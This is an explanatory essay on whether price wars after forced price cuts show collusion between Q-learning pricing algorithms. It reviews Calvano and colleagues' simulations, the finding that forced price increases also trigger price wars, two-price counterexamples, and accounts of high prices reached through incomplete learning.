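# Reward–punishment responses as evidence of collusion between Q-learning pricing algorithms

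## Why was a price war after a price cut taken as proof of collusion?

Algorithmic pricing means letting software set a firm's prices. Some of this software follows fixed rules, and some learns by trying out prices and recording the profit that follows. Economists have asked whether two learning programs in the same market could come to charge cartel prices without being designed to. The best-known evidence that they could comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), in which pairs of simple learning algorithms competed in a simulated market. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, the other lowered its price too, and both prices stayed low for a few periods before climbing back. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this price war as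 punishment for the cut, which they took as the sign that the algorithms were colluding.

The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *AI and collusion* (2026) lists the paper among the studies that support concern about pricing software. Economists still dispute whether a price war after a price cut shows collusion, partly because a forced price increase also sets off a price war. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) reproduced that result.

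### High prices and collusion

In a competitive market, each firm sets the price that earns it the most given what its rivals charge. If two firms compete only once, the Nash price is the one at which neither can earn more by changing its own price alone. Both could earn more by raising prices together, up to the monopoly price, which maximises their joint profit. Any price above the Nash price is called supracompetitive.

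Firms can end up with prices above the competitive level without colluding, for instance by lobbying a government for a price floor. For this reason, Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, defines collusion by firms' strategies in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2019), which also gives the price-floor example. Firms collude when they follow a reward–punishment scheme, in which a firm that keeps to the high price can expect high prices from its rivals later, and a firm that departs from it can expect low ones. Because no court enforces the arrangement, the penalty has to be severe enough to make departing unprofitable, and each firm must find it worthwhile to carry the penalty out.

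The simplest scheme of this kind is a trigger strategy. In Harrington's illustration, two firms each choose a low or a high price. Each earns 2 per period if both choose the low price and 4 if both choose the high price. If only one chooses the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. In a single round, both firms choose the low price because it earns more whatever the rival does. If they meet every period, each can instead charge the high price until one of them charges the low price, after which both charge the low price forever. A firm that undercuts then gains 2 today and loses 2 in every later period. If δ is the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of profit next period, the later losses are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. This is at least as much as the gain whenever δ is one half or more, so firms that are patient enough keep the price high out of self-interest.

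The low prices have to last long enough to deter undercutting, but they need not last forever. Harrington also describes a milder rule, with one period of low prices and then a return to the high price, and says it works for firms that care enough about the future. With these payoffs it narrowly fails, because undercutting gains a firm 2 now and loses it 2 one period later, and a firm that discounts the future at all values the gain more than the loss. Two periods of low prices would be enough for any δ above about 0.62. A price war can therefore follow a price cut and still be too short or too shallow to deter it.

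Learning algorithms can also keep prices high without colluding if they fail to learn that a price cut would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues point to an experiment by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which learning algorithms held output below the competitive level, and even further below it when they had no memory or gave no weight to the future. Punishment cannot sustain collusion under those conditions, so a failure to optimise was the likelier explanation. Calvano and colleagues argue that the difference matters in practice because firms would soon drop software that performed so poorly.

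Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, covers agreements, and courts look for some act of communication between the firms rather than a reward–punishment scheme. Harrington concludes that collusion without communication is lawful, and that firms whose programs learned to collude would probably escape liability. May (2026), in *Fully automated collusion out of US antitrust laws’ reach, Utah enforcer says*, reports a similar opinion from an assistant attorney general in Utah, while *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) offers a legal theory under which existing law does cover such cases. Courts settled on communication partly because nobody can observe a punishment strategy in a manager's mind, but an investigator can feed prices into a program and record what it charges in response. Harrington therefore proposes prohibiting certain collusive pricing algorithms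 outright, in which case a test for reward–punishment schemes would become evidence in court.

### The simulated market

Calvano and colleagues built a market with two firms, each selling its own version of a product at a cost of 1 per unit. Both set their prices at the same moment in every period. The quantity that firm 1 sells follows the logit formula, a standard model of how buyers choose among similar goods:

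q₁ = e^((a − p₁)/μ) / [ e^((a − p₁)/μ) + e^((a − p₂)/μ) + e^(a₀/μ) ]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, a = 2 is the quality of each product, and a₀ = 0 represents buying neither. The parameter μ = 0.25 measures how different buyers consider the products; the smaller it is, the more readily they switch to the cheaper one. Firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, who rebuilt the simulation independently, give a Nash price of about 1.473 and a monopoly price of about 1.925. The formula gives each firm a profit of about 0.223 at the Nash price and about 0.337 at the monopoly price. The algorithms choose among 15 evenly spaced prices from 1.43 to 1.97.

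Each firm sets its price with Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run payoff of each action in each state. A state is the pair of prices the firms charged in the previous period. Each firm can choose from 15 prices, so there are 15 × 15 = 225 states. For each state, the algorithm stores 15 estimates, one per price, in a Q-table of 3,375 numbers. Because the state includes the rival's last price, the table can encode a punishment for a price cut.

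Usually the algorithm charges the price with the highest estimate in the current state. It then changes a single number in the table, the one for the state s it was in and the price a it charged:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [ π + δ × highest Q in s′ ]

Here π is the profit just earned and s′ is the next state. The learning rate α sets how far one new experience shifts the old estimate. The experiment examined most closely uses α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95.

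Suppose both firms charged 1.78 last period, and one algorithm now tries 1.62 while its rival stays at 1.78. The demand formula gives it a profit of 0.355, more than the 0.323 it would have earned at 1.78. Let the old estimate for this move be 6.40, and let the highest estimate in the new state be 6.20, which is modest because low prices have tended to follow from there. For comparison, a profit of 0.323 in every period forever is worth 6.46. The bracket comes to 0.355 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.245, and the new estimate to 0.85 × 6.40 + 0.15 × 6.245 = 6.377. The estimate for undercutting has fallen, even though undercutting raised profit that period. The table can therefore come to include the profit lost to a rival's later response, even if nobody programmed the idea of retaliation.

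The algorithm must also try prices that look poor, since otherwise most entries in the table would never improve. In period t it picks a price at random with probability e^(−βt). With β = 0.000004, the value in the main experiment, that probability is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million, and it keeps falling towards zero. Through random choice alone, the algorithm visits each entry about 20 times. No theorem guarantees that two such algorithms will converge, because each is learning about a rival that keeps changing. A session counted as converged once neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 periods. Nearly all sessions converged, taking from about 400,000 to several million periods.

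Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of α and β that they tried. They measured the profit gain, which is average profit after training on a scale where 0 per cent is Nash profit and 100 per cent is monopoly profit. The profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent over the whole range of parameters, and 85 per cent in the main experiment. About 64 per cent of the sessions in the main experiment ended in constant prices, and the rest ended in price cycles, most of them two periods long.

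Calvano and colleagues also ran the algorithms in settings where collusion cannot be an equilibrium. In the online appendix, they report a profit gain of only 18.5 per cent for algorithms without memory, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 percentage points of that. With memory but a discount factor (δ) of 0.35, the gain was 16 per cent. It rose again at still lower values of δ, contrary to theory, and they suspect this is because δ also affects the speed of learning. Since the algorithms priced almost competitively where nothing else was rational, they inferred by elimination that the high prices elsewhere came from more sophisticated strategies. For direct evidence, they examined the trained pricing rules.

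### The forced price cut

In the forced-deviation test, researchers take a trained pair of algorithms and freeze their policies, or pricing rules, by switching off learning and experimentation. In period 0 both algorithms charge the prices they have settled on. In period 1 the researchers force one of them to charge the price that would earn it the most in that period alone, given the rival's current price. The rival still charges its usual price, because its rule depends only on the previous period's prices. From period 2 both algorithms follow their own rules again, and the researchers record the path of both prices, known as an impulse response.

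In sessions where both algorithms charge the same price, the most common price is 1.78. From there, the most profitable one-period cut is to about 1.62. In the next period, the rival lowers its price by about 13 per cent, to about 1.54, and the algorithm that made the cut lowers its own price further, to about 1.56. Both prices then rise again. Most of the price wars lasted five to seven periods, with an average of 5.7 in the main experiment.

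In the same example, the cut loses money because of the price war that follows. The firm earns 0.355 instead of 0.323 in period 1, a gain of 0.032. In period 2, at prices of 1.56 and 1.54, it earns about 0.248, a loss of 0.075. One period of the price war costs the firm more than twice what it gained from the cut, and its profit stays reduced for several more periods. Calvano and colleagues put the overall loss at 3 to 4 per cent of the firm's discounted future profit. They repeated the exercise for every possible price cut on the grid and found the same pattern. The paper reports that more than 95 per cent of cuts were unprofitable, while the summary in its appendix gives 93.6 per cent for the main experiment.

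Some details of the price paths convinced the researchers that the rival was punishing the price cut. The rival's price fell by roughly the same proportion whether the forced cut was large or small, and after a small cut both prices went below the imposed level. The researchers argued that a stable system mechanically returning to its resting point would be unlikely to overshoot like this, whereas a punishment might well. They also found that the profit gain was higher where the rival cut its price more deeply, with a correlation of 76 per cent, and took this as further evidence of genuine collusion. This correlation looks like weaker evidence than the rest, because the paper's tables show the rival's price landing at roughly 1.5 to 1.6 wherever it started, so a pair with higher prices, and hence higher profits, has further to fall.

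Trigger strategies, in which firms answer a price cut with permanently low prices, never appeared in the experiments. The paper attributes this to random experimentation, which would sooner or later have set off the permanent punishment and trapped both firms in it. It likens the price wars more to the "stick-and-carrot" schemes of the economist Dilip Abreu, in which a short, harsh punishment precedes a return to high prices, although here the punishment was milder and the return gradual. In 92 per cent of sessions, prices came back to their long-run level from every one of the 225 states, including states in which both firms had departed from it.

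The pattern itself is well established. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso forced a price cut in 1,024 pairs of algorithms they had trained, the rival's price fell in 1,013 of them and both prices returned to their earlier course in 1,006.

### Equilibrium checks and caveats

A firm can depart from a high price in many ways besides a forced one-period cut. Calvano and colleagues therefore calculated the best response to each frozen policy, meaning the strategy that earns a firm the most against it, and compared this with what the other algorithm had learned. If each policy is a best response to the other, the pair forms a strategy equilibrium. In the main experiment, 50.5 per cent of sessions met this standard in the states that the pair reached. The rate was 67 per cent where prices were constant and under 3 per cent where they ran in cycles of three periods or more. On average, an algorithm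 gave up 0.2 per cent of the profit it could have earned, and the average loss never exceeded 1.2 per cent for any combination of α and β. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the high prices did not depend on poor optimisation.

However, a threat concerns states that a pair does not normally reach. Subgame perfection, a stricter standard, requires best responses in all 225 states, including those in the price war, and the trained pairs almost never met it. Calvano and colleagues did not find this surprising for algorithms that learn purely by trial and error. The average loss over all states was still below 2 per cent.

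They called their conclusions tentative. Even if each period lasted only a few minutes, the learning would take years in a real market. Both firms used the same kind of algorithm, and neither had lasting cost shocks of its own. Such shocks would make it hard to tell whether a rival was cheating or its costs had fallen. Coordination was also specific to the pair of algorithms that had trained together. When trained algorithms were matched with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 per cent and recovered only with further learning.

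Two robustness checks in the appendix fit poorly with the idea that punishment keeps prices high. When the algorithms remembered two periods instead of one, a forced price cut lost money in only 44 per cent of sessions, yet the profit gain was still 57 per cent. The figures were similar when another firm entered and left the market at random. Calvano and colleagues point to the much larger Q-tables in these variants, which leave the algorithms with less experience of each state. If that is right, a good part of the extra profit in these variants came from incomplete learning, which the forced price cut was meant to rule out as an explanation.

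## What did Epivent and Lambin find when an algorithm raised its price?

Calvano and colleagues wanted to know why a firm charging a high price does not undercut its rival, so they forced their algorithms to cut prices but never to raise them. They still described the algorithms as punishing "any move away from the agreed upon prices", and their diagram of one training session gave this broader claim some support. From every pair of prices other than the one the algorithms had settled on, both prices first fell towards the competitive level and then climbed back. In some of those pairs, one firm was charging more than usual. A price war is an odd response to that, because the firm has not cheated its rival, which gains customers from the higher price.

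In *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes* (2024, first circulated as a working paper in 2022), Epivent and Lambin found that aggressive price wars follow price increases as well as price cuts. They also found that algorithms can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash outcome, and that they penalise departures from those outcomes too.

### The price war after a price increase

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the upward test on the same 1,024 trained pairs they had used for the downward test. They froze both policies, forced one algorithm to raise its price to the monopoly level for a single period, and recorded what both algorithms charged over the next 40. In 960 pairs the rival cut its price, from about 1.78 to about 1.51, and prices then recovered as they had in the downward test. The response was almost as common as in the downward test, where the rival cut its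 price in 1,013 pairs, and almost as large as the average cut of 0.30 in that test.

Unlike the original study, Epivent and Lambin restarted each pair of algorithms from random prices every 10,000 periods during training. This probably gave the algorithms extra practice at recovering from unusual prices, which could have affected the results. They also trained five pairs without restarts, under the original stopping rule, and report that all their results held, though five pairs is a small sample.

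The demand formula from the original simulation gives the following profits per period.

| Prices | Firm that raises its price | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.322 |
| One rises to 1.925, the rival stays at 1.775 | 0.260 | 0.396 |
| Both charge 1.51 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Both charge 1.925 | 0.337 | 0.337 |

A firm that raises its price alone loses 0.062 in that period even if its rival does nothing, and the rival gains 0.074. Undercutting, by contrast, raises the firm's profit until the rival responds. Collusion therefore needs a penalty for price cuts, but not for a lone price increase.

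The rival also loses from the price war. If both firms charge 1.51 in the next period, the rival earns 0.084 less than usual, which is more than it gained from the other firm's price increase. Charging 1.51 would also be a poor way to exploit a firm that stayed at 1.925. The most profitable price would then be about 1.66, and the rival would earn more by leaving its price at 1.775 than by cutting it to 1.51. The cut makes sense only if the other firm lowers its price too. Against a price of 1.55, for example, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.51. Perhaps each algorithm's rule is suited to a partner that also cuts its price after any disturbance.

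Firms in a cartel have another reason to tolerate price increases. A firm might raise its price to invite its rival to follow. If the rival matched 1.925, each firm would earn 0.337 instead of 0.322, and the firm that moved first would recover its loss within five periods, even after discounting. The algorithms start a price war instead, which makes the monopoly price harder to reach and may help explain why so many pairs end up below it.

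Part of the explanation may lie in how Q-learning represents prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, points out that it treats them as an unordered set of options, with no information about which is higher. The states after a price increase and after a price cut are different rows of the Q-table, and the algorithm learns what to charge in each row separately. It could learn to treat the two differently only from the profits it has earned in those states. It does earn profits in both, because random experimentation produces increases as well as cuts. A price of 1.78 is the tenth-lowest of the 15 on the grid, so five of the 14 possible departures from it are increases.

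The upward test also weakens Calvano and colleagues' argument that overshooting after a small price cut is a sign of punishment. After a forced increase, the rival's price also moves well away from its resting point. By the same reasoning, this movement would be punishment too, even though the increase had raised the rival's profit.

### Outcomes worse than Nash

In the standard simulation, most of the available prices lie above the Nash price. Epivent and Lambin also looked at a price grid shifted below the Nash price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso recount that the algorithms there punished increases towards the Nash price. In *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) likewise summarise Epivent and Lambin as finding that the algorithms punish price increases even when they have learned to charge less than the competitive price.

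Repeated-game theory allows two profit-seeking firms to behave like this, and the same demand formula provides an example. Suppose both firms charge 1.30. Each earns about 0.146, well below the Nash profit of 0.223. If only one firm changed its price, its most profitable choice would be about 1.405, which would earn it 0.155. The firms will therefore stay at 1.30 only if something deters them from raising their prices.

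Two firms can sustain a price of 1.30 with a simple rule. Each firm charges 1.30 if both charged 1.30 or both charged 1.20 last period, and charges 1.20 otherwise. A firm that departs from 1.30 gains at most 0.009, then earns 0.098 instead of 0.146 during a period at 1.20. With a discount factor of 0.95, that later loss is worth 0.045. A firm that refuses to join the price war by charging more than 1.20 gains at most 0.023, but it brings on another period of low prices, which again costs it 0.045. Neither departure is profitable, so two firms following this rule are in equilibrium in every state, including those inside the price war. The rule needs only one period of memory, so a Q-table with these prices on its grid could represent it.

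Returning to the Nash price would not punish either firm here, because both earn more at Nash than at 1.30. They can keep prices below Nash only by threatening each other with an even worse outcome. Cartels sustain high prices with the same kind of threat, but here it leaves both firms with lower profits than they would earn under ordinary competition.

Epivent and Lambin found that algorithms can respond to departures from their usual prices with price wars, even when the prices they return to are bad for both firms. A price war is therefore poor evidence that the algorithms are protecting a profitable arrangement. Epivent and Lambin accept that the behaviour they observed can occur in equilibrium, but their finding does not show that the trained algorithms had reached one. The algorithms might instead have failed to discover that higher prices would be more profitable, and a price war after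 a forced increase is compatible with either explanation.

The result also depends on which prices the algorithms can choose. Calvano and colleagues extended their price grid down to just below cost while keeping all the high prices. Their algorithms never settled on the very low prices, and the profit gain stayed above 60 per cent. Outcomes worse than Nash are therefore probably uncommon when high prices are available.

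### Is punishing price increases compatible with collusion?

Defenders of the original interpretation have a good answer from economic theory. A collusive scheme prescribes a path of prices and a response to departures from it, and the response need not depend on the direction of the departure. In Abreu's schemes, a firm that charges too much during a price war restarts the punishment. Otherwise, a firm could avoid its share of the losses by raising its price.

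Firms also lose no profit by threatening to punish price increases, as long as nobody raises a price. Two firms could follow the rule "return to low prices after any change" for years without fighting a price war. Harrington's definition of collusion covers this rule too, provided the punishment is severe enough to deter departures. His own example does not show how a rival should respond to an increase, because each firm in it has only two possible prices and already charges the higher one.

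Frick goes further and argues that a rise to the monopoly price disrupts the equilibrium, so the rival should punish it even though the rival benefits. This seems too strong, because an equilibrium requires that no departure be profitable, and a lone increase from 1.775 to 1.925 loses money even without punishment. Frick's own algorithms, which use neural networks and can choose any price within a range, do not obviously follow such a principle either. Frick describes one representative pair as playing something like tit-for-tat, with each algorithm charging low prices when its rival's are low and high prices when they are high. Algorithms that followed this rule consistently would match a price increase instead of punishing it.

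According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Epivent and Lambin object that a rule punishing price increases has no counterpart in documented human collusion. This matters because the case for calling the algorithms collusive relied partly on their resemblance to a cartel. The algorithms' price wars looked like cartel discipline because they followed price cuts, which cartel members would regard as cheating. If price wars also follow price increases, which cost the firm money and benefit its rival, the resemblance is much weaker. Epivent and Lambin say their results shed light on how high algorithmic prices relate to the standard mechanisms of human collusion, but they do not claim to have ruled collusion out.

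In a separate conference abstract, Lambin makes a much stronger claim, that simultaneous learning causes the high prices and the apparent reward–punishment schemes are spurious. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also go beyond the 2024 article, arguing that the pattern of falling and recovering prices cannot, on its own, identify the mechanism behind it. The upward test supports their caution about the evidence better than it supports Lambin's conclusion about the algorithms. An economist who observes a price war after an increase cannot tell whether it comes from a collusive rule that punishes every departure or from a pair of algorithms whose prices tend to fall and recover after any disturbance.

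The upward test also leaves intact the original finding that a forced one-period price cut usually loses money. But it casts doubt on the further inference, drawn from the price war, that the algorithms have learned a strategy for punishing cheating.

Later studies that cite the finding have mostly tested something else. Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025), in *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, treat it as part of a wider doubt about whether Q-learning algorithms earn high profits through sophisticated strategies or by failing to exploit each other. They studied a market in which firms choose quantities, so restricting output is equivalent to charging a high price. Algorithms with memory produced about 40 units in total, while those without memory produced close to the Nash equilibrium quantity of 48. When the researchers forced a firm to choose the most profitable quantity for a single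 period, the change was not profitable for either firm in more than 60 per cent of simulations.

These results suggest that memory matters and that the algorithms often make a one-period deviation unprofitable. They do not show how the algorithms respond to a price increase, because the forced change normally makes a firm sell more, as a price cut does. Testing the equivalent of a price increase would mean making one firm sell less than usual and recording whether its rival responds by selling much more.

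Conjeaud and colleagues also look for reward–punishment schemes by recording how trained algorithms react to price cuts. They compare these reactions with those of untrained algorithms, which helps to separate what the algorithms learned from what they would have done anyway. To find out whether the algorithms learned to punish undercutting specifically, the researchers would also need to force price increases.

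## Can the same pattern appear without a collusive strategy?

Two firms can go through a price cut, a price war and a return to high prices even though one of them never punishes the other. *Artificial Collusion* by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) gives an example, using a version of the standard simulation with only two prices so that every possible strategy can be written down.

### A counterexample with two prices

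Each firm charges either the monopoly price, labelled C for "comply", or the Nash price, labelled D for "defect". If both charge C, each earns 0.3375 per period, and if both charge D, each earns 0.2229. If only one charges D, it earns 0.3679 and the other earns 0.1180. These incentives form a prisoner's dilemma, as in Harrington's two-price illustration.

Four letters describe a strategy that depends only on last period's prices. They give, in order, the firm's price after both firms charged C, after it charged C and its rival D, after it charged D and its rival C, and after both charged D. In the example, the first firm plays CCDC and the second plays CDCC. The forced-deviation test on the first firm runs as follows.

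| Period | First firm | Second firm | First firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | 0.3375 |
| 1 | D (forced) | C | 0.3679 |
| 2 | D | D | 0.2229 |
| 3 | C | C | 0.3375 |

In period 2, the second firm has just charged C while its rival charged D, so it follows its second letter and charges D. The first firm follows its third letter and also charges D. After this period of low prices, both firms follow their fourth letters and return to C. The first firm gains 0.0304 from the cut and loses 0.1146 one period later, so the cut loses money whenever the discount factor δ is above 0.2653, far below the standard 0.95.

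These strategies are not in equilibrium, because the first firm's second letter is C, which means it keeps charging the high price if the second firm undercuts it. The second firm could therefore charge D forever and earn 0.3679 in every period, while the first firm earned 0.1180. The second firm keeps its price high only because it has not learned that undercutting is more profitable, and the test was supposed to rule out this kind of failure to optimise.

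Forcing the second firm to cut its price would reveal the problem, because the first firm would not react and the cut would be profitable. With two prices, testing both firms is enough to establish whether undercutting is profitable. If a firm always charges D after its rival has undercut it, the rival can never undercut it twice in a row. Each gain of 0.0304 must be followed by a period in which the rival earns at most 0.2229, which makes undercutting unprofitable at any δ above 0.2653. The counterexample therefore weakens mainly tests that examine only one firm in each pair, or only the path of prices. With 15 prices, a firm has many more ways to deviate, and a single forced cut cannot test them all.

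The working paper also objects that Calvano and colleagues published average price paths, which could hide many pairs that behaved quite differently. In the replication by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the rival cut its price in nearly all pairs, which largely answers this objection. The counterexample is harder to dismiss because it concerns what a price path can prove even when every pair follows it.

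### Which strategies do the algorithms learn?

With two prices there are 16 strategies and 256 pairs, so den Boer and colleagues could check every pair for equilibrium. At δ = 0.95, once experimentation has died away, three pairs are equilibria, and in each of them both firms use the same strategy. The first strategy is always-defect (DDDD). The second is grim trigger (CDDD), the permanent punishment that Calvano and colleagues never observed. The third is win-stay-lose-shift (CDDC), in which a firm keeps its price after a good profit and changes it after a poor one, so it charges C if both firms charged the same price last period and D otherwise.

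After a forced cut, two firms playing win-stay-lose-shift charge exactly the prices in the table above, with both at D for one period before they return to C. Here, though, either firm would respond this way to a cut by the other, so both face the threat.

The researchers then trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning algorithms on the two-price market. About 41 per cent of the pairs reached win-stay-lose-shift, 2.4 per cent grim trigger and 3.6 per cent always-defect. The remaining 53 per cent or so reached no equilibrium. By the end of training, both firms were charging the high price about 75 per cent of the time. Even if the win-stay-lose-shift and grim-trigger pairs had always charged the high price, they would account for only about 43 of those 75 percentage points, so a good part of the high pricing must have come from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium.

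The working paper concludes that the algorithms do not "systematically" learn to collude, but by that it means every time, which is a very demanding standard. It also applies the stricter standard of subgame perfection, so some of the 53 per cent may deter undercutting and fail the test only because of what they would do during a price war. The fact that 41 per cent of the simulations ended at the same pair of strategies, out of 256 possible pairs, is also unlikely to be chance. The combined share of win-stay-lose-shift and grim trigger rose from 46 per cent to 54 per cent when experimentation died away ten times more slowly, and fell to 16 per cent when it died away ten times faster. In this small market, better-trained algorithms were more likely to end in a collusive equilibrium.

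The 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion* in *Management Science* accepts that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria, but only on timescales that do not matter to the firm. At δ = 0.95, the working paper calculates that everything a firm earns after period 165 contributes less than 0.1 per cent of its discounted profit, whereas training in the standard simulation takes at least 400,000 periods. That is a strong reason to doubt that a firm would adopt the software in order to collude, but it has no bearing on whether the trained algorithms are colluding. The working paper showed that, for most pairs in the 15-price market, their price paths could not establish collusion, but it did not show that those pairs were non-collusive.

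*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examines the strategies that Q-learning adopts in a wider range of prisoner's dilemmas. Each player earned 50 for defecting alone, 12 for cooperating alone, 25 if both defected, and 32, 40 or 48 if both cooperated. The researchers combined each of the three rewards for mutual cooperation with four discount factors and trained 1,000 pairs of algorithms for every combination. When the reward and the discount factor were low, nearly all the algorithms learned to always defect. When both were high, many learned win-stay-lose-shift or tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move. The algorithms hardly ever learned grim trigger, although people playing the same game often use it. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) likewise reports that the most successful Q-learning algorithms in a simplified market played win-stay-lose-shift.

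At the highest reward and with δ at 0.9 or more, however, the most common strategy was one the researchers call win-shift-lose-shift (DDDC). It cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round, so two algorithms using it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. If one algorithm defects in a round when both were due to cooperate, it earns 50 instead of 48, both defect in the next round, and then cooperation resumes. On a graph this would look like a price cut, a punishment and a recovery, but the strategy does not deter defection, because the rival would have defected in that round anyway.

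More experimentation made win-stay-lose-shift more common and eventually made win-shift-lose-shift rarer, at least where cooperation was valuable. This fits the view that thorough training favours strategies that really do punish. So does the result for the lowest reward. With a reward of 32, δ at 0.95 and a great deal of experimentation, 92 per cent of the algorithms learned to defect always. Win-stay-lose-shift would not have deterred defection there, because a player would gain 18 by defecting and lose only 7 in the single round of punishment. Kasberger and colleagues find the result notable because they regard win-stay-lose-shift as an equilibrium in this case, but with their payoffs it is not one.

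The algorithms did not always adopt it where it would have worked. With a reward of 40 and δ at 0.9, more experimentation reduced cooperation from about 40 to about 20 per cent. When algorithms changed partners within a large group during training, win-shift-lose-shift disappeared and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. What two algorithms learn therefore depends on the training procedure as well as on the incentives in the market.

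### High prices without punishment

If some pairs keep prices high without deterring undercutting, the high prices must have another cause. Lambin's *Less than meets the eye* (2024) attributes them to the algorithms experimenting at the same time. Early in training, both choose prices largely at random, so each learns what a price earns against a rival that is also choosing at random. These estimates become wrong once the rival stops choosing at random, but an algorithm corrects an estimate only when it charges that price again, which happens less often as experimentation declines.

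Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, in the 15-price market, the most profitable reply to a rival choosing prices at random is about 1.58. The algorithm's first estimates are therefore already highest for a price above the Nash price of 1.473. Lambin's model simplifies the process into a phase of pure experimentation followed by a phase with none. The two-price market shows how such a process could end in high prices.

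Suppose two identical algorithms have no memory and place no weight on future payoffs, so each keeps one estimate for C and one for D. Against a random rival, D earns 0.295 on average and C earns 0.228. When experimentation stops, both algorithms charge D. Each now earns only 0.223, so the estimate for D falls. With a learning rate of 0.15, it drops below the estimate for C after 17 periods, and both algorithms switch to C together. Each then earns 0.3375, so the estimate for C rises while the estimate for D stays near 0.228. Undercutting would earn 0.368, but neither algorithm tries it. Even if one later tried D by chance, its estimate for D would rise only to about 0.249. The estimate for D would exceed the estimate for C only after roughly ten such trials.

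Neither algorithm punishes the other in this example, and neither could, because they have no memory. But the outcome depends on their switching together, since an algorithm that switched alone would earn 0.118 and soon go back to D. Estimates formed through real experimentation are noisy, so the two algorithms would not normally switch at exactly the same time. Still, Kasberger and colleagues explain win-shift-lose-shift by a similar coincidence, in which both algorithms abandon mutual defection at about the same time.

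Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that algorithms with one period of memory can also become stuck at a high price. The algorithms start with every estimate at zero. If all the firms happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase, they never try undercutting and never learn that it is profitable. The same proof works for the competitive price. It relies on one lucky sequence of choices, so it shows that firms can become stuck this way, but not that they often do. The paper also gives conditions under which the algorithms learn grim trigger instead.

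Lambin's stronger claim, that the price wars are not what keeps prices high, rests partly on the finding that algorithms without memory also reach supracompetitive prices in the standard simulation. But Calvano and colleagues had found a profit gain of only 18.5 per cent without memory, compared with 85 per cent with it. Lambin's mechanism could explain all of the larger gain only if it were far more powerful in algorithms with memory. That is possible, since those algorithms have 225 times as many estimates to correct, but the result without memory does not show it.

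If outdated estimates are the problem, correcting them should bring prices down. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, tested this in a market where two firms sell identical goods at a cost of 2 per unit and the monopoly price is 10. Their algorithms had no memory and gave no weight to the future, so punishment was impossible. In one version, each algorithm updated only the estimate for the price it had charged, as in the standard simulation. The median price settled at 8.34, and no run ended below 5.06. In the other version, each algorithm also calculated what it would have earned at every other price, given its rival's price, and updated all its estimates. All 100 runs settled at 2.13, a Nash price, after about 105 periods.

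At a shared price of 8.34, each firm earns about 3.2, and a firm that undercut slightly would earn almost twice as much. An algorithm of the first kind does not undercut because when it last tried the slightly lower prices, its rival's price was lower still and it earned nothing. An algorithm of the second kind recalculates the value of those prices every period.

Such recalculation requires knowledge of demand, which a real firm may lack, but the algorithms did not need a complete model. Giving them only the information that a higher price reduces sales lowered prices much more effectively than adding random experiments did. When Asker and colleagues gave the algorithms memory and made them weigh future profits, full updating still produced lower prices than the standard method, though prices could remain above the Nash level. They attribute part of the remaining excess to incentives like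 those in a trigger strategy, but find that a significant part has nothing to do with punishment.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) accept that learning algorithms can reach high prices by mistake. They call collusion genuine if algorithms refrain from undercutting because their rivals would retaliate, and spurious if the algorithms have missed a chance to earn more. In their view, the difference depends largely on how the algorithms explore.

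Asker and colleagues started their algorithms with profit estimates higher than any profit they could earn. Each price an algorithm tried earned less than estimated, so the algorithm switched to another. This method, known as optimistic initialisation, makes an algorithm explore without any random choices, but exploration stops once the profit from some price matches its estimate. The algorithms in the 2020 simulation started with realistic estimates and explored by choosing prices at random.

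Calvano and colleagues compared the two methods in a market with identical goods, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Without memory, optimistic algorithms settled on high prices, while randomly exploring ones almost always settled on the lowest available price above cost, about 1.07. With one period of memory, optimistic algorithms charged high prices even when they gave almost no weight to the future (δ near zero), so the threat of retaliation could not explain those prices. Randomly exploring algorithms priced competitively when δ was low and raised their prices only as δ increased, eventually earning more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit.

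The forced-deviation test gave matching results. Patient algorithms that had explored at random punished a departure from the high price. Optimistic algorithms with no memory, or with δ close to zero, did not. The test can therefore detect at least some cases of spurious collusion. But in the two-price counterexample, a pair passes the test although one firm never punishes. Calvano and colleagues still count the price wars that follow price increases as part of genuine collusion, though they find it puzzling that algorithms would learn them by trial and error.

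Collusion would make prices rise with δ, because punishment deters only firms that care about the future. Slow learning can produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone does not establish collusion. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, studied algorithms without memory in markets where the firm with the lower price wins all the customers. They proved that such algorithms end at the Nash price if they keep experimenting for long enough, but that the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as δ rises. If experimentation stops after a fixed schedule, algorithms with a high δ can therefore be left with high prices, even though they have no means of punishing anyone.

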